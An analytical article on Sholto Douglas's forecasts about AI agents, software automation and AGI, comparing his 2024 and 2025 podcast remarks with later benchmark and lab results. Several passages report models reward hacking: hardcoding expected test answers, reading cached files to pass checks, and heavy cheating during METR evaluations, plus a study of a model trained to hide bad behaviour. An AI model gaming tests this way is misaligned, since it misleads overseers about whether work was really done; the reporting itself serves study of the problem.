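# Sholto Douglas's forecasts of AI agents, remote work and AGI, and how they have fared

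## What Douglas expected in March 2024

Sholto Douglas is an AI researcher who worked on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and later joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In two long conversations with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in March 2024 and May 2025, he said how soon he expected AI to take over parts of software work and then office work more widely. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who studies how language models work internally, took part in both.

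Douglas studied robotics and then worked as a consultant at McKinsey. He wrote in his cover letter to the firm that he wanted to learn what people do at work so he could understand how to automate it. He did his own AI research at night and on weekends until James Bradbury, then an engineer at Google, noticed his technical questions online and got in touch. When Patel first interviewed him, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), Douglas had been in the field for about a year and a half. He had worked mostly on inference, which is running a model after it has been trained, and on designing models that run fast. When Patel interviewed the pair again in 2025, Douglas was at Anthropic, scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

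### Agents, AGI and remote workers

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. Few people used agents in early 2024. Most people who used AI models typed a request into a chat window and copied the answer out by hand.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Kannegieter (2024) uses it in *AI Timelines and National Security* to mean technology that can complete and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Patel and his guests used the term in March 2024 without defining it.

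The phrase "drop-in remote worker" became widely known only after that interview. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularized it in a book-length essay released on June 4, 2024. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and works alone for weeks to finish a large project. Later that month, Axios summarized the 165-page essay in ten takeaways for general readers in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

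Forecasters were already using remote work to measure AI progress by then. In *AI Timelines*, an exchange online by April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated how long it would be before AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years. Douglas did not use Aschenbrenner's phrase in March 2024, and his forecasts from that month were narrower.

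### Why agents had not taken off

Patel put to him the common explanation that models could not stay with a task for hours or weeks, and the idea that longer context windows might fix this. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and Google had recently extended Gemini's to a million tokens, or word fragments. Douglas had worked on long context and thought people underrated it. A model that can read a whole code base before it starts in effect skips the first weeks a new employee would spend learning it. In one of Google's tests, Gemini learned an obscure human language from material placed in its window, and did better than a human expert who had spent a couple of months on it.

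Even so, he thought that too few "nines of reliability", rather than short context, were holding agents back. The term refers to the nines in a success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. An agent has to complete many steps in succession, so a model that usually gets a single step right can still fail at nearly every long task.

Patel objected that this was the same problem described differently, since a long task is just a long chain of steps. Douglas agreed, but his remedy was to make models more reliable at the basic tasks. The models he had in mind solved these about 90% of the time, and he said that at 99%, chaining the tasks together would stop being a problem.

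If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*.

| Success rate per step | Ten steps | A hundred steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 6 to 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Each extra nine of reliability lets the model complete a chain of steps roughly ten times as long with the same odds of success. The table also shows that Douglas's remark about 99% holds only for short chains. At that rate, a chain of ten steps succeeds about nine times in ten, but a chain of a hundred fails more often than not, so a day of work might require 99.9% or 99.99% reliability per step.

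This is why he expected agents to become useful fairly suddenly. The loss, the measure of error that falls as a model trains, might drop only a little from one model to the next. But if that small gain raised the model's success rate from 90% to 99% per step, a ten-step task would go from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time, and agents that nobody wanted would become usable. He said that models of the class of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the strongest of the day, were not good enough, but that the next increase in model scale might make them reliable enough.

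Bricken connected this to a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in large models. If a test counts an answer as right only when several tokens in a row are correct, the score stays near zero as the model improves, then rises sharply. Douglas added that a smoother measure can reveal the earlier progress. For example, one can track whether a model solves a coding problem once in a thousand tries, then once in a hundred, then once in ten. On this view, an attentive observer could have anticipated agents, even though users would experience a sudden improvement.

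The calculation does not account for an agent correcting its own errors. A programmer whose code fails reads the error message and tries again, and an agent that can do the same does not fail the whole task because of one bad step. Aschenbrenner made a similar point three months later in Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), where he described two paths to agents. He credited Douglas with the first, which he called the brute-force way, in which scaling brings more nines of reliability. The second was "unhobbling", his word for removing the handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. A model of that time got stuck after a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought. If it learned to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them, it might work coherently through millions of tokens, or months of thought. He guessed that this would take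 between six months and three years to work out.

There was already some evidence that agents did not have to wait for the next increase in scale. Aschenbrenner reports results on a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The bare GPT-4 model completed 5% of the tasks, the version released to the public 20%, and the same underlying model with better post-training, tools and supporting software nearly 40%. This nearly eightfold gain came without a larger model. Reliability could still have been the problem, since the tools and further training may well have worked by making each step less likely to fail. By May 2025, however, Douglas himself no longer favoured that explanation, and told Patel that reliability was "probably not what's limiting them".

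### The forecasts

Douglas made his most concrete prediction when Patel asked whether AI research would accelerate itself into an "intelligence explosion" if a laboratory could run a thousand copies of Douglas as agents. Douglas said it seemed very clear to him that "in the next couple of years" there would be systems able to do "many of the software engineering tasks that I do" from day to day. He expected them to speed up his work dramatically, and with it the rate of progress, but he said that limited compute, or processing power, would hold the process back. Researchers always had more experiments to run than chips to run them on, so they had to wait, much as biologists wait for their cells to grow.

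Doing "many of the tasks" is much less than doing the whole job, as Douglas's account of his working day shows. He described a cycle of picking an idea, testing it at several model sizes and working out why it had failed, and said the work was not a matter of producing thousands of lines of code. The Gemini team was short of compute and taste, meaning judgement about which experiments deserve the compute. If the team had needed more engineers, it could have drawn on Google's workforce, which he put at 180,000 or more. He guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster. He pictured AI as an excellent assistant in this process, taking on subtasks and letting a researcher code several times faster. He called that plausible, but said nobody had good tests for it.

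Bricken was bolder in the same conversation, and thought it very plausible that AI would automate "most of my tasks" within the next few years or even sooner, given a few more nines of reliability and long context at a low price. Douglas said "many" tasks, and gave a shorter and slightly firmer timeline.

Douglas was more guarded about the next generation of models. He thought that each tenfold increase in compute added more nines of reliability, while reasoning improved less than proportionally. Patel took this as bad news for the business, because the next models might disappoint if GPT-4 had opened up few uses that GPT-3.5 could not already serve and every further gain cost exponentially more. Douglas replied that the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been huge, and that another like it would be "ridiculous". He expected the next generation to be very smart and far more reliable, but did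 not expect a leap to "utter genius".

A little later, worried that listeners would think him pessimistic, he said that even if the jumps became smaller, there would be "extremely smart, very reliable agents over the next couple of orders of magnitude". He was forecasting in terms of compute, with each order of magnitude a tenfold increase, and did not convert the forecast into dates. Assuming GPT-4's training run cost about $100 million, he thought private companies could plausibly fund the next tenfold increases, to $1 billion, $10 billion and even $100 billion.

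How soon two orders of magnitude would arrive depends on whether one counts only raw training compute or also improvements in algorithms, which let a model do more with the same chips. Aschenbrenner told Patel that raw training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which implies a wait of four years. His essay counts both and gives a best guess of about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, which implies a wait of under two years. Douglas's forecast could therefore mean reliable agents in 2025 or in 2028, and he said nothing that would settle which.

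Patel imagined a firm made up entirely of AI agents and trained end to end on whether it made a profit. Douglas said this would work in the limit and called it the dream of reinforcement learning, but he expected other methods to work first. Profit is a sparse signal because it comes rarely and only after many actions. If the client never likes what the system produces, the system never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from. People would have to supply finer signals, with great care. Douglas favoured training data made up of reasoning that someone could check, and he pointed to research at Google DeepMind that had generated geometry proofs in bulk, verified them and trained a model on the correct ones.

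For the same reason, he thought early AI systems in business would look like several agents talking to one another. He expected people to want separate components they could trust, inspect and improve. He thought handing everything to "this giant black box company" would not work at first, but allowed that it might later.

Douglas said very little about AGI. When Patel suggested that it would come from many researchers' marginal improvements adding up, rather than from a single algorithm discovered overnight, Douglas said that this felt like the correct story. He also "generally" accepted Patel's argument that if AGI had not arrived by about GPT-7, progress might stall for a long time, because the next model would cost too large a share of the economy. In more than three hours of conversation, he gave no year for AGI or for an AI that could take over a remote worker's job. Aschenbrenner gave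 dates of 2027 to 2028 for the latter. The two men knew each other, and Patel mentioned dinners at which they and a few others worked out questions for his guests, but nothing Douglas said on the record in March 2024 commits him to those dates.

### Measuring tasks by their length

Douglas thought that the tests available then could not show how close any of this was. Academic benchmarks mostly posed single problems, such as a mathematics or university-level exam question. MMLU, a widely quoted multiple-choice test across academic subjects, is a poor measure of whether a model can do a job, because a job is a long series of connected tasks.

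Douglas considered SWE-bench the best available exception. It gives a model real problem reports from software projects on GitHub and asks it to fix the code. Models were doing badly at it. Aschenbrenner puts GPT-4's score at about 2%, and that of Devin, an early coding agent, at between 14% and 23%. Douglas noted that even these tasks would take a person less than an hour. Patel had also heard the complaint that the test gave a model one attempt, with no chance to run its code and correct it as a programmer would.

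Douglas wanted researchers to divide the tasks in an occupation into pieces lasting minutes, hours or days, then measure how often a model completes pieces of each length and how well it chains them together. The results would indicate how far AI could automate a given family of jobs, and they would give economists something better than exam scores to reason from. He made the case again when discussing the intelligence explosion, saying that the field should be trying "very, very hard" to measure how much of a software engineer's job AI could do, and then to project the trend forward. METR later built its best-known measurements on much the same idea.

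## How his view had changed by May 2025

When Patel asked in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* what had changed in the year since the first interview, Douglas answered that reinforcement learning on language models had "finally worked". He said researchers now had an algorithm that could make a model perform as well and as reliably as a human expert, given the right feedback in training. He thought the evidence was conclusive only in competitive programming and mathematics.

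He measured AI progress by the intellectual difficulty of a task and the time it takes. He thought models could already do the most intellectually difficult tasks in many areas. He saw only the "first stumbling steps" of agents that could work for long stretches, but he expected much better evidence of them by the end of 2025. Bricken's example was Claude Plays Pokémon, a public experiment in which Anthropic's model plays a video game. Each new version got further but was still painful to watch, and Bricken attributed most of its trouble to how the model used its memory system.

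### Rewards that a computer can check

AI companies had already used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn raw language models into chatbots. In this method, people choose the better of two answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Douglas said this brought models closer to what people wanted without necessarily making them better at hard problems. People are poor judges of answers and tend to favour longer ones.

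Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates. A programmer writes unit tests, which are short programs that call the function with chosen dates and compare the result with the known answer. The model then writes many versions of the function, and a computer runs each one against the tests and rewards those that pass. Training makes the model more likely to write code like the versions that passed, and the cycle repeats on other problems.

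Models can also cheat. If a test expects the answer 12 for one pair of dates, a model can write a line that returns 12 for those dates without doing the calculation. Douglas said models did this when they could work out what a test was checking, sometimes by looking through the cached files Python leaves behind when it runs. The code passes and earns the reward, so training reinforces the cheating. He considered tests imperfect but much closer to a true signal than human preference.

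He thought this also explained why models had improved faster at software than at most other work. A programmer can check whether code compiles and passes its tests, but no comparable check exists for whether an essay is great. Douglas expected AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer, because scientific work has more steps that someone can verify. AI research also looked suitable to him, since a researcher can measure whether a change has reduced a model's error.

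The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, which was the difficulty Douglas had raised in 2024 about training an AI firm on its profits. By 2025 he thought language models had largely got past it, because what they learn from text lets them solve some tasks from the start. He made the same point when Patel asked why language models should be different from AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that taught itself Go and chess. AlphaZero had also looked general and reached superhuman level, yet it had not been a few additions away from AGI. Douglas replied that board games suit reinforcement learning unusually well, because one player always wins and so every game gives a reward. On real work, he said, a system needs a general understanding of language and the world before it can earn any reward, and AlphaZero never had that "first rung".

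Patel also raised a study from Tsinghua University, which suggested that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, because a model without the extra training could solve the same problems given enough attempts. Douglas thought the researchers had probably used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than had gone into the original models, and he pointed out that DeepMind's game-playing systems had learned things no human player knew. The dispute matters less for agents than it seems to, because someone who hands over a task wants it done on the first attempt. Training that makes a model reliable is therefore valuable even if the model could already succeed occasionally.

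### From reliability to context

Patel regretted that they had not recorded predictions the year before, and asked whether Douglas would have expected agents to be only this capable by now. Douglas said software engineering was roughly on track. He had expected agents to be a little better at computer use (operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard), and he called the shortfall a "temporary lapse". The transcript of the first interview, which Patel published as *How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind*, contains no forecast about computer use, so that expectation can't be checked against the record.

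By May 2025, Douglas had withdrawn his 2024 explanation that agents fell short because they had too few nines of reliability. He now thought they could handle very difficult intellectual problems when the problem was contained and they had the relevant material in front of them. They struggled when they lacked context, when a change ran across many files, or when the task was vague and they had to explore and experiment to find out what it required. His new rule of thumb was that models do well on tasks for which developers can build a good feedback loop, and struggle on others.

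He also thought users were getting much less out of the models than they could. When an agent failed at a task, he often did it himself. Patel remarked that an employer will spend weeks giving a new hire feedback, but people give up on a model within minutes, and Douglas agreed.

Bricken disagreed, saying, "I still think that it's the nines of reliability." He said this diagnosis had been right in 2024, when people mostly used models through a chat window. As evidence that it still was, he said models could do far more than the average user assumed if someone set them up well. He cited the journalist Kelsey Piper's long prompt for working out where a photograph was taken, which told the model to consider five hypotheses and assign each a probability. Bricken doubted that the model would do as well without such prompting, though he had not tested this.

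This example arguably supports Douglas's explanation more than Bricken's, since the prompt supplies the kind of guidance that Douglas said agents lacked. But the two explanations overlap, because an agent that lacks information is also more likely to get each step wrong. They still predict different failures. If reliability is the limit, an agent should fail more often as a task gets longer, however clear the instructions are. If context and scope are the limit, it might finish a long task with precise instructions and fail at a short, vague one. Neither man offered measurements that would show which explanation is right.

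### Why computer use should follow software

Patel doubted that computer use was close, because a real job involves interruptions and changing priorities, and screen images take up space in a model's context window. Douglas said the images took up less space than Patel supposed, and that he saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering. He argued that developers could turn everything on a screen into tokens, and that models could already draw boxes around objects in an image and reason about difficult concepts. The only difference he saw was that computer use was slightly harder than mathematics or coding to fit into a feedback loop.

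He blamed the slow progress largely on the laboratories' priorities. He described small numbers of people working on computer use under severe time pressure and doing their best, rather than the thousand that outsiders might imagine. He said coding was more valuable and somewhat easier, so it made sense to assign the next available person to it. Researchers also liked to work on the kinds of intelligence they respected in themselves, so they were impressed by a model that could beat them in a mathematics competition but not by one that was better at building an Excel spreadsheet.

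Patel's main objection was that the clumsy demonstrations of computer use in 2025 might be at the stage language models had reached in 2007, and might need new techniques, different data and far more compute, not just a few more months. In 2007 Google researchers trained a language model on two trillion tokens. It was an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. The work looks far-sighted now, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017.

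Douglas reasonably answered part of this by pointing out that a 2007 language model lacked the basic capabilities, whereas a 2025 model could already see, read and reason. His argument is weaker on feedback. He had come to believe that a good feedback loop determines whether a model becomes good at a task, so a difference in feedback could matter most. A unit test can check code in seconds, but to train a model to book a flight, someone has to build a safe copy of a booking site and a program that checks whether the model bought the right ticket at the right price, then do something similar for thousands of other tasks.

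Patel had earlier asked for public evidence that success in mathematics and code would carry over to other fields. Douglas cited OpenAI research in which doctors wrote criteria for marking answers to medical questions, and models proved good at both answering and marking. He concluded that a model could probably apply any marking scheme that an ordinary person could follow. That would make feedback easier to produce, but it does not show that training in one field improves performance in another.

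Bricken's project was better evidence of that. Anthropic researchers had trained a model to behave badly in hidden ways and challenged other teams to work out what was wrong. Bricken gave a version of Claude the tools his team used to inspect models, and it found the problem on its own. Douglas noted that nobody had trained Claude for this work, which draws on both coding and a grasp of language. He expected such transfer to become obvious as labs spent more on reinforcement learning.

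Patel then asked what it would mean if even weakly robust computer-use agents had not arrived by May 2026. Douglas said he would be "extremely surprised" and would take it as a sign that something about computer use was "strangely difficult". He said he would lengthen his timelines, but was not sure by how much.

He made one exception. If agents had become dramatically better at software while computer use remained poor, he might conclude that the laboratories had put all their people and money into software. He did not expect this, because he thought computer use was valuable enough for them to work on. Still, the exception makes his view much harder to disprove. Douglas had already explained the disappointing progress up to 2025 in the same way, and outsiders cannot easily see how a laboratory divides its staff. A failure would count clearly against his view only if there were good evidence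 that the companies had tried hard to improve computer use.

### AGI and "this decade or bust"

Douglas gave no date for AGI in this interview either. He came closest when he argued that everyone should have a say in what values AI should have, and asked listeners to assume for the argument that something with human-level intelligence would exist "in a few years". The remark suggests that he found the timing plausible, but he gave no probability and did not define human-level intelligence.

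Douglas was more definite about a shortage of chips. He thought it "highly likely" that inference, the running of trained models, would hit a severe bottleneck in 2027 and 2028 while chipmakers caught up. Patel estimated that the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and expected 100 million by 2028. By a rough estimate, one H100 computes about as fast as a human brain, so 100 million would be enough for 100 million AI workers, and demand might far exceed that. Douglas expected tens of millions of "geniuses in a data center" rather than enough AI workers to suddenly double the world's population.

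His own arithmetic implied a much larger number. He guessed that an H100 could generate about 1,000 tokens a second, and Patel cited a paper that put human thought at about 10 tokens a second, which would make each chip equal to 100 people. At that rate, 100 million chips would equal 10 billion people, more than the world's population. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, so the size of the shortage depends heavily on how much computation useful work takes. The forecast also assumed that AI agents were already doing real jobs, because Patel had asked about that scenario.

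In his broadest remark about timing, Douglas agreed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers Patel had recently interviewed, that if AGI had not arrived by around 2030, the chance of its arriving in any given year would fall. They argued that past advances had needed enormous increases in compute, which could not continue much beyond 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and eventually the economy itself. Douglas said a conversation between him and Aschenbrenner had become the section of *Situational Awareness* called "this decade or bust".

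Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute brings a 20% chance of AGI. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the chance is about 11% a year. If growth slows to tenfold a decade, it drops to about 2%. AGI would then either come fairly soon, before growth slows, or might take a very long time, which is why Douglas spoke of a distribution with two peaks. He thought the next few years were especially promising because companies had so far spent much less on reinforcement learning than on the original training of their models, and could increase that spending quickly.

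People can accept this argument and still disagree about which peak is more likely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil later gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The 2040 date is much sooner than his earlier median of 40 years for remote jobs, but still well beyond the end of the decade.

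### The two interviews compared

| Question | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What holds agents back? | Too few nines of reliability | Missing context, broad or vague tasks, weak feedback loops |
| What will drive progress? | Mainly larger models, with each tenfold increase in compute adding reliability | Reinforcement learning on results that a computer can check |
| Software work | Many of his own daily tasks "in the next couple of years" | Close to a junior engineer's day of work by about May 2026 |
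| Drop-in remote worker | Not discussed | Very likely in two years, almost certain in five |
| AGI | No date, but a window that might close after about GPT-7 | No date, but "this decade or bust" |

The clearest change is in the first row, because Douglas himself said his earlier description had probably been wrong. His view of what would drive progress changed less than the table suggests. The training that succeeded by 2025 used answers that a computer could check quickly, much like the verified reasoning he had favoured in 2024. He now expected the tasks to grow longer over the next year or two, perhaps as far as "make money on the internet". That goal is easy to measure but gives a model many ways to misbehave.

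One software forecast is given as a share of Douglas's own tasks and the other in hours of a junior engineer's work, so comparing them does not show whether he had come to expect faster progress. There is no earlier forecast about remote workers to compare. Both times he discussed AGI, he accepted the same basic argument that progress would slow once compute became too expensive to keep multiplying.

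Douglas gave no dates in 2024, but he may have had some in mind. In August 2026, the investor Joe Lonsdale interviewed him and Nicholas Marwell, a colleague at Anthropic. The news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published an abridged Chinese translation, *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), in which Douglas recalls becoming convinced in about 2020 that the field was heading for AGI in the 2020s. However, he was looking back six years, and nothing he said in the March 2024 interview confirms it.

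## How the predictions due by the end of 2026 have fared

Douglas invited listeners to hold him to the predictions he made in May 2025. Most of them have come due, as has his looser forecast from 2024. A prediction counts as met if systems that existed by the due date could do what he described, under any conditions he set. It is partly met if they could do only some of it, or succeeded too rarely to be reliable. It is late if systems gained the ability after that date, and missed if they still lack it. It is open if the date has not passed or the evidence is inconclusive.

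### A couple of hours or a whole day

He told Patel to expect, between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents that could get through nearly as much as a junior engineer does in a day, or could manage "a couple of hours" of "quite competent" work on their own. Taken literally, these are different thresholds, about eight hours and about two. He may have thought of them as the same amount of work, since an experienced engineer can often finish in two hours what takes a junior all day. Because he said "or", the forecast comes true if agents meet the lower threshold.

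Bricken agreed with the forecast but said the models' abilities were uneven. He said they could already save a person a whole day on routine website code. A fair test therefore has to cover many kinds of task, because one impressive example proves little.

The best-known test of this sort comes from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model should complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent on each task six times, checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time,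 and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

METR's professionals average about five years of experience but start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. That makes them a fairly good match for Douglas's forecast. A junior engineer would probably take longer, though, so work that fills a junior's day may take METR's professionals well under eight hours.

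The relevant model for May 2025 is OpenAI's o3. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts its time horizon at about two hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives later figures from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Date | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | About 2 hours | Perhaps 12 to 30 minutes |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
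| May 2026, general release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| May 2026, general release | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| May 2026, selected organisations only | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| December 2026 | No reliable measurement | | |

The 80% figure for o3 is an estimate, made by assuming that its 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, as in the later models.

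### Why the success rate matters

An employer who hands over a day's work wants it done more than half the time. A simple model shows how much a stricter standard shortens the horizon. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is one half to the power *t*/*h*. An agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% then has these horizons at higher success rates:

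| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

On this model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured gap is wider for every recent AI model, with the 50% horizon ranging from about four times the 80% horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro to about ten times for Claude Opus 4.6. Measurement error may explain part of the difference. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) notes that uncertainty about how long tasks take people tends to lower the 80% figures, and to raise the 50% figures for the strongest models.

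But the assumption of a constant failure rate also looks wrong. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, had mixed results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded in all six runs on about a third of these tasks and failed in all six on another third. If failures occurred at random and at a constant rate over time, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only a few percent of the tasks. The result depended largely on something about the task other than its length.

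This is relevant to the disagreement between Douglas and Bricken over what holds agents back. It is evidence against the simplest version of the "nines of reliability" explanation, in which every step has the same small chance of failure. It does not establish Douglas's alternative, that agents lack context and struggle with vague tasks, because METR makes all its tasks self-contained and clearly specified. The model may instead fail some tasks because they contain one step it cannot do.

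METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The verdict on software agents

o3 could already handle about two hours of work at a 50% success rate when Douglas made the forecast, so that rate is too easy a standard for the lower bar. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5.2 fell short in December 2025. By May 2026 the best generally available model was close, at 90 minutes, and the restricted Mythos Preview had passed two hours, although its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. The restricted model counts because Douglas predicted that such agents would exist, not that everyone would have access to them. On self-contained software tasks, his forecast of a couple of hours came true, but only just in time.

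The prediction of a full day's work has been partly met. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. No model METR had measured by May came near eight hours at an 80% success rate.

These figures probably overstate the agents' abilities somewhat. METR estimates that correcting for noisy task lengths could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and cannot rule out a cut of 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Cheating also inflates the results. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes. Code that passes a test may also be poor. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions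 to SWE-bench problems, often for quality or for breaking a project's conventions. This makes the "quite competent" part of the prediction harder to establish than the "a couple of hours" part.

Douglas had also expected much more conclusive evidence of long-running agents by the end of 2025. That prediction came true, as the leading 50% time horizon roughly tripled between May and December.

Current agents are harder to measure. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks take a person that long. In June 2026 it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so much that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR endorsed none of these numbers.

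When METR (2026) announced its revised set of tasks, it estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and its current fit gives 129 days. Projecting that pace forward from Mythos Preview in April gives time horizons of roughly 60 hours at a 50% success rate and 11 hours at 80% by December 2026. If the trend has held, agents can now do a day of self-contained software work four times in five, about half a year after Douglas's deadline.

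### Work inside the AI companies

In the 2024 forecast, from Patel's *How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind*, Douglas expected AI to do many of his own software tasks within a couple of years, dramatically speeding up his work and AI progress. The forecast is due around March 2026. METR's tidy tasks are an imperfect guide to whether it came true, because engineers at an AI company work in large code bases with a lot of unwritten knowledge.

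OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work much closer to his. It estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is far below what METR's horizons would lead one to expect, since a generally available model was already succeeding half the time on METR's tasks at 12 hours of work in February.

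The two numbers measure different things. Research at a leading AI company is harder than most engineering, and its staff choose which tasks to hand over, perhaps including some that are unlikely to succeed but take little effort to try. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat METR's time horizons as hours of ordinary work. It also means the verdict on "a couple of hours" of independent work applies only to well-specified tasks.

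The results also vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code. Douglas worked mainly on inference when he made the forecast, so the weakest area is close to the job he had in mind.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the six months to September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention. A junior engineer's day would fall in that range, so this is another reason to call the prediction of a full day of work only partly met.

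The forecast about his own tasks still counts as met, mainly because "many" is a modest claim. Engineers do many tasks each day that take less than an hour, and by March 2026 the best public models had 80% horizons longer than that. If Douglas had said "most", or specified inference work, the OpenAI figures would be strong evidence against his forecast.

Evidence on the promised speed-up comes from a study of Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

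The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

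METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

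This part of the forecast is late. A doubled pace would justify the word "dramatically", but the best evidence for it dates from about half a year after the forecast fell due. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed more to the acceleration of late 2025, so much of AI's contribution may have come after March 2026.

### Photoshop, flights and taxes

The computer-use predictions are more vivid, and several are harder to score. Patel asked whether by May 2026 he could tell a model to open Photoshop and apply three effects in sequence, some of which required selecting a particular photo. Douglas answered, "Totally." Patel said he assumed flight booking would then be "totally solved", and Douglas replied, "Yeah, totally."

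The first of these is a clear, narrow task, but the second is much more demanding because "solved" implies that the agent almost never buys the wrong ticket. If a booking takes 30 actions and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, about one booking in four goes wrong. At 99.9%, about one in 34 does. A demonstration in which an agent books one flight would therefore not show that the problem is solved.

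The customer may not care how the agent does either task, but only operating the screen tests Douglas's claim that computer use would follow software. Photoshop accepts scripts, so a model that is good at coding can apply three effects without using the mouse. An airline or travel company can likewise give an agent a purpose-built connector that returns flights and prices as structured text.

What agents are able to do may also differ from what customers can get. A capable agent may be unable to book a flight because the site blocks automated visitors or the customer won't give it a credit card. And a company can sell a booking assistant that works only because its engineers have connected it to a few cooperative airlines.

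METR's time horizons can't be used to settle either prediction, because its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software could therefore have a very short one for navigating an unfamiliar website. The Photoshop and flight predictions remain unresolved without dated trials of agents using the actual software and websites.

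Patel and Douglas argued longest about taxes. Patel wanted an agent that would go through every receipt, look in his Amazon account and decide which purchases were business expenses. Douglas first said this would happen "if someone at one of the labs cares about it", and Patel objected that this was "not a real prediction". When pressed about May 2026, Douglas said he did not think a model would do Patel's taxes autonomously "with a high degree of trust". He thought it could click through TurboTax, the American tax-filing program, but might well miss something.

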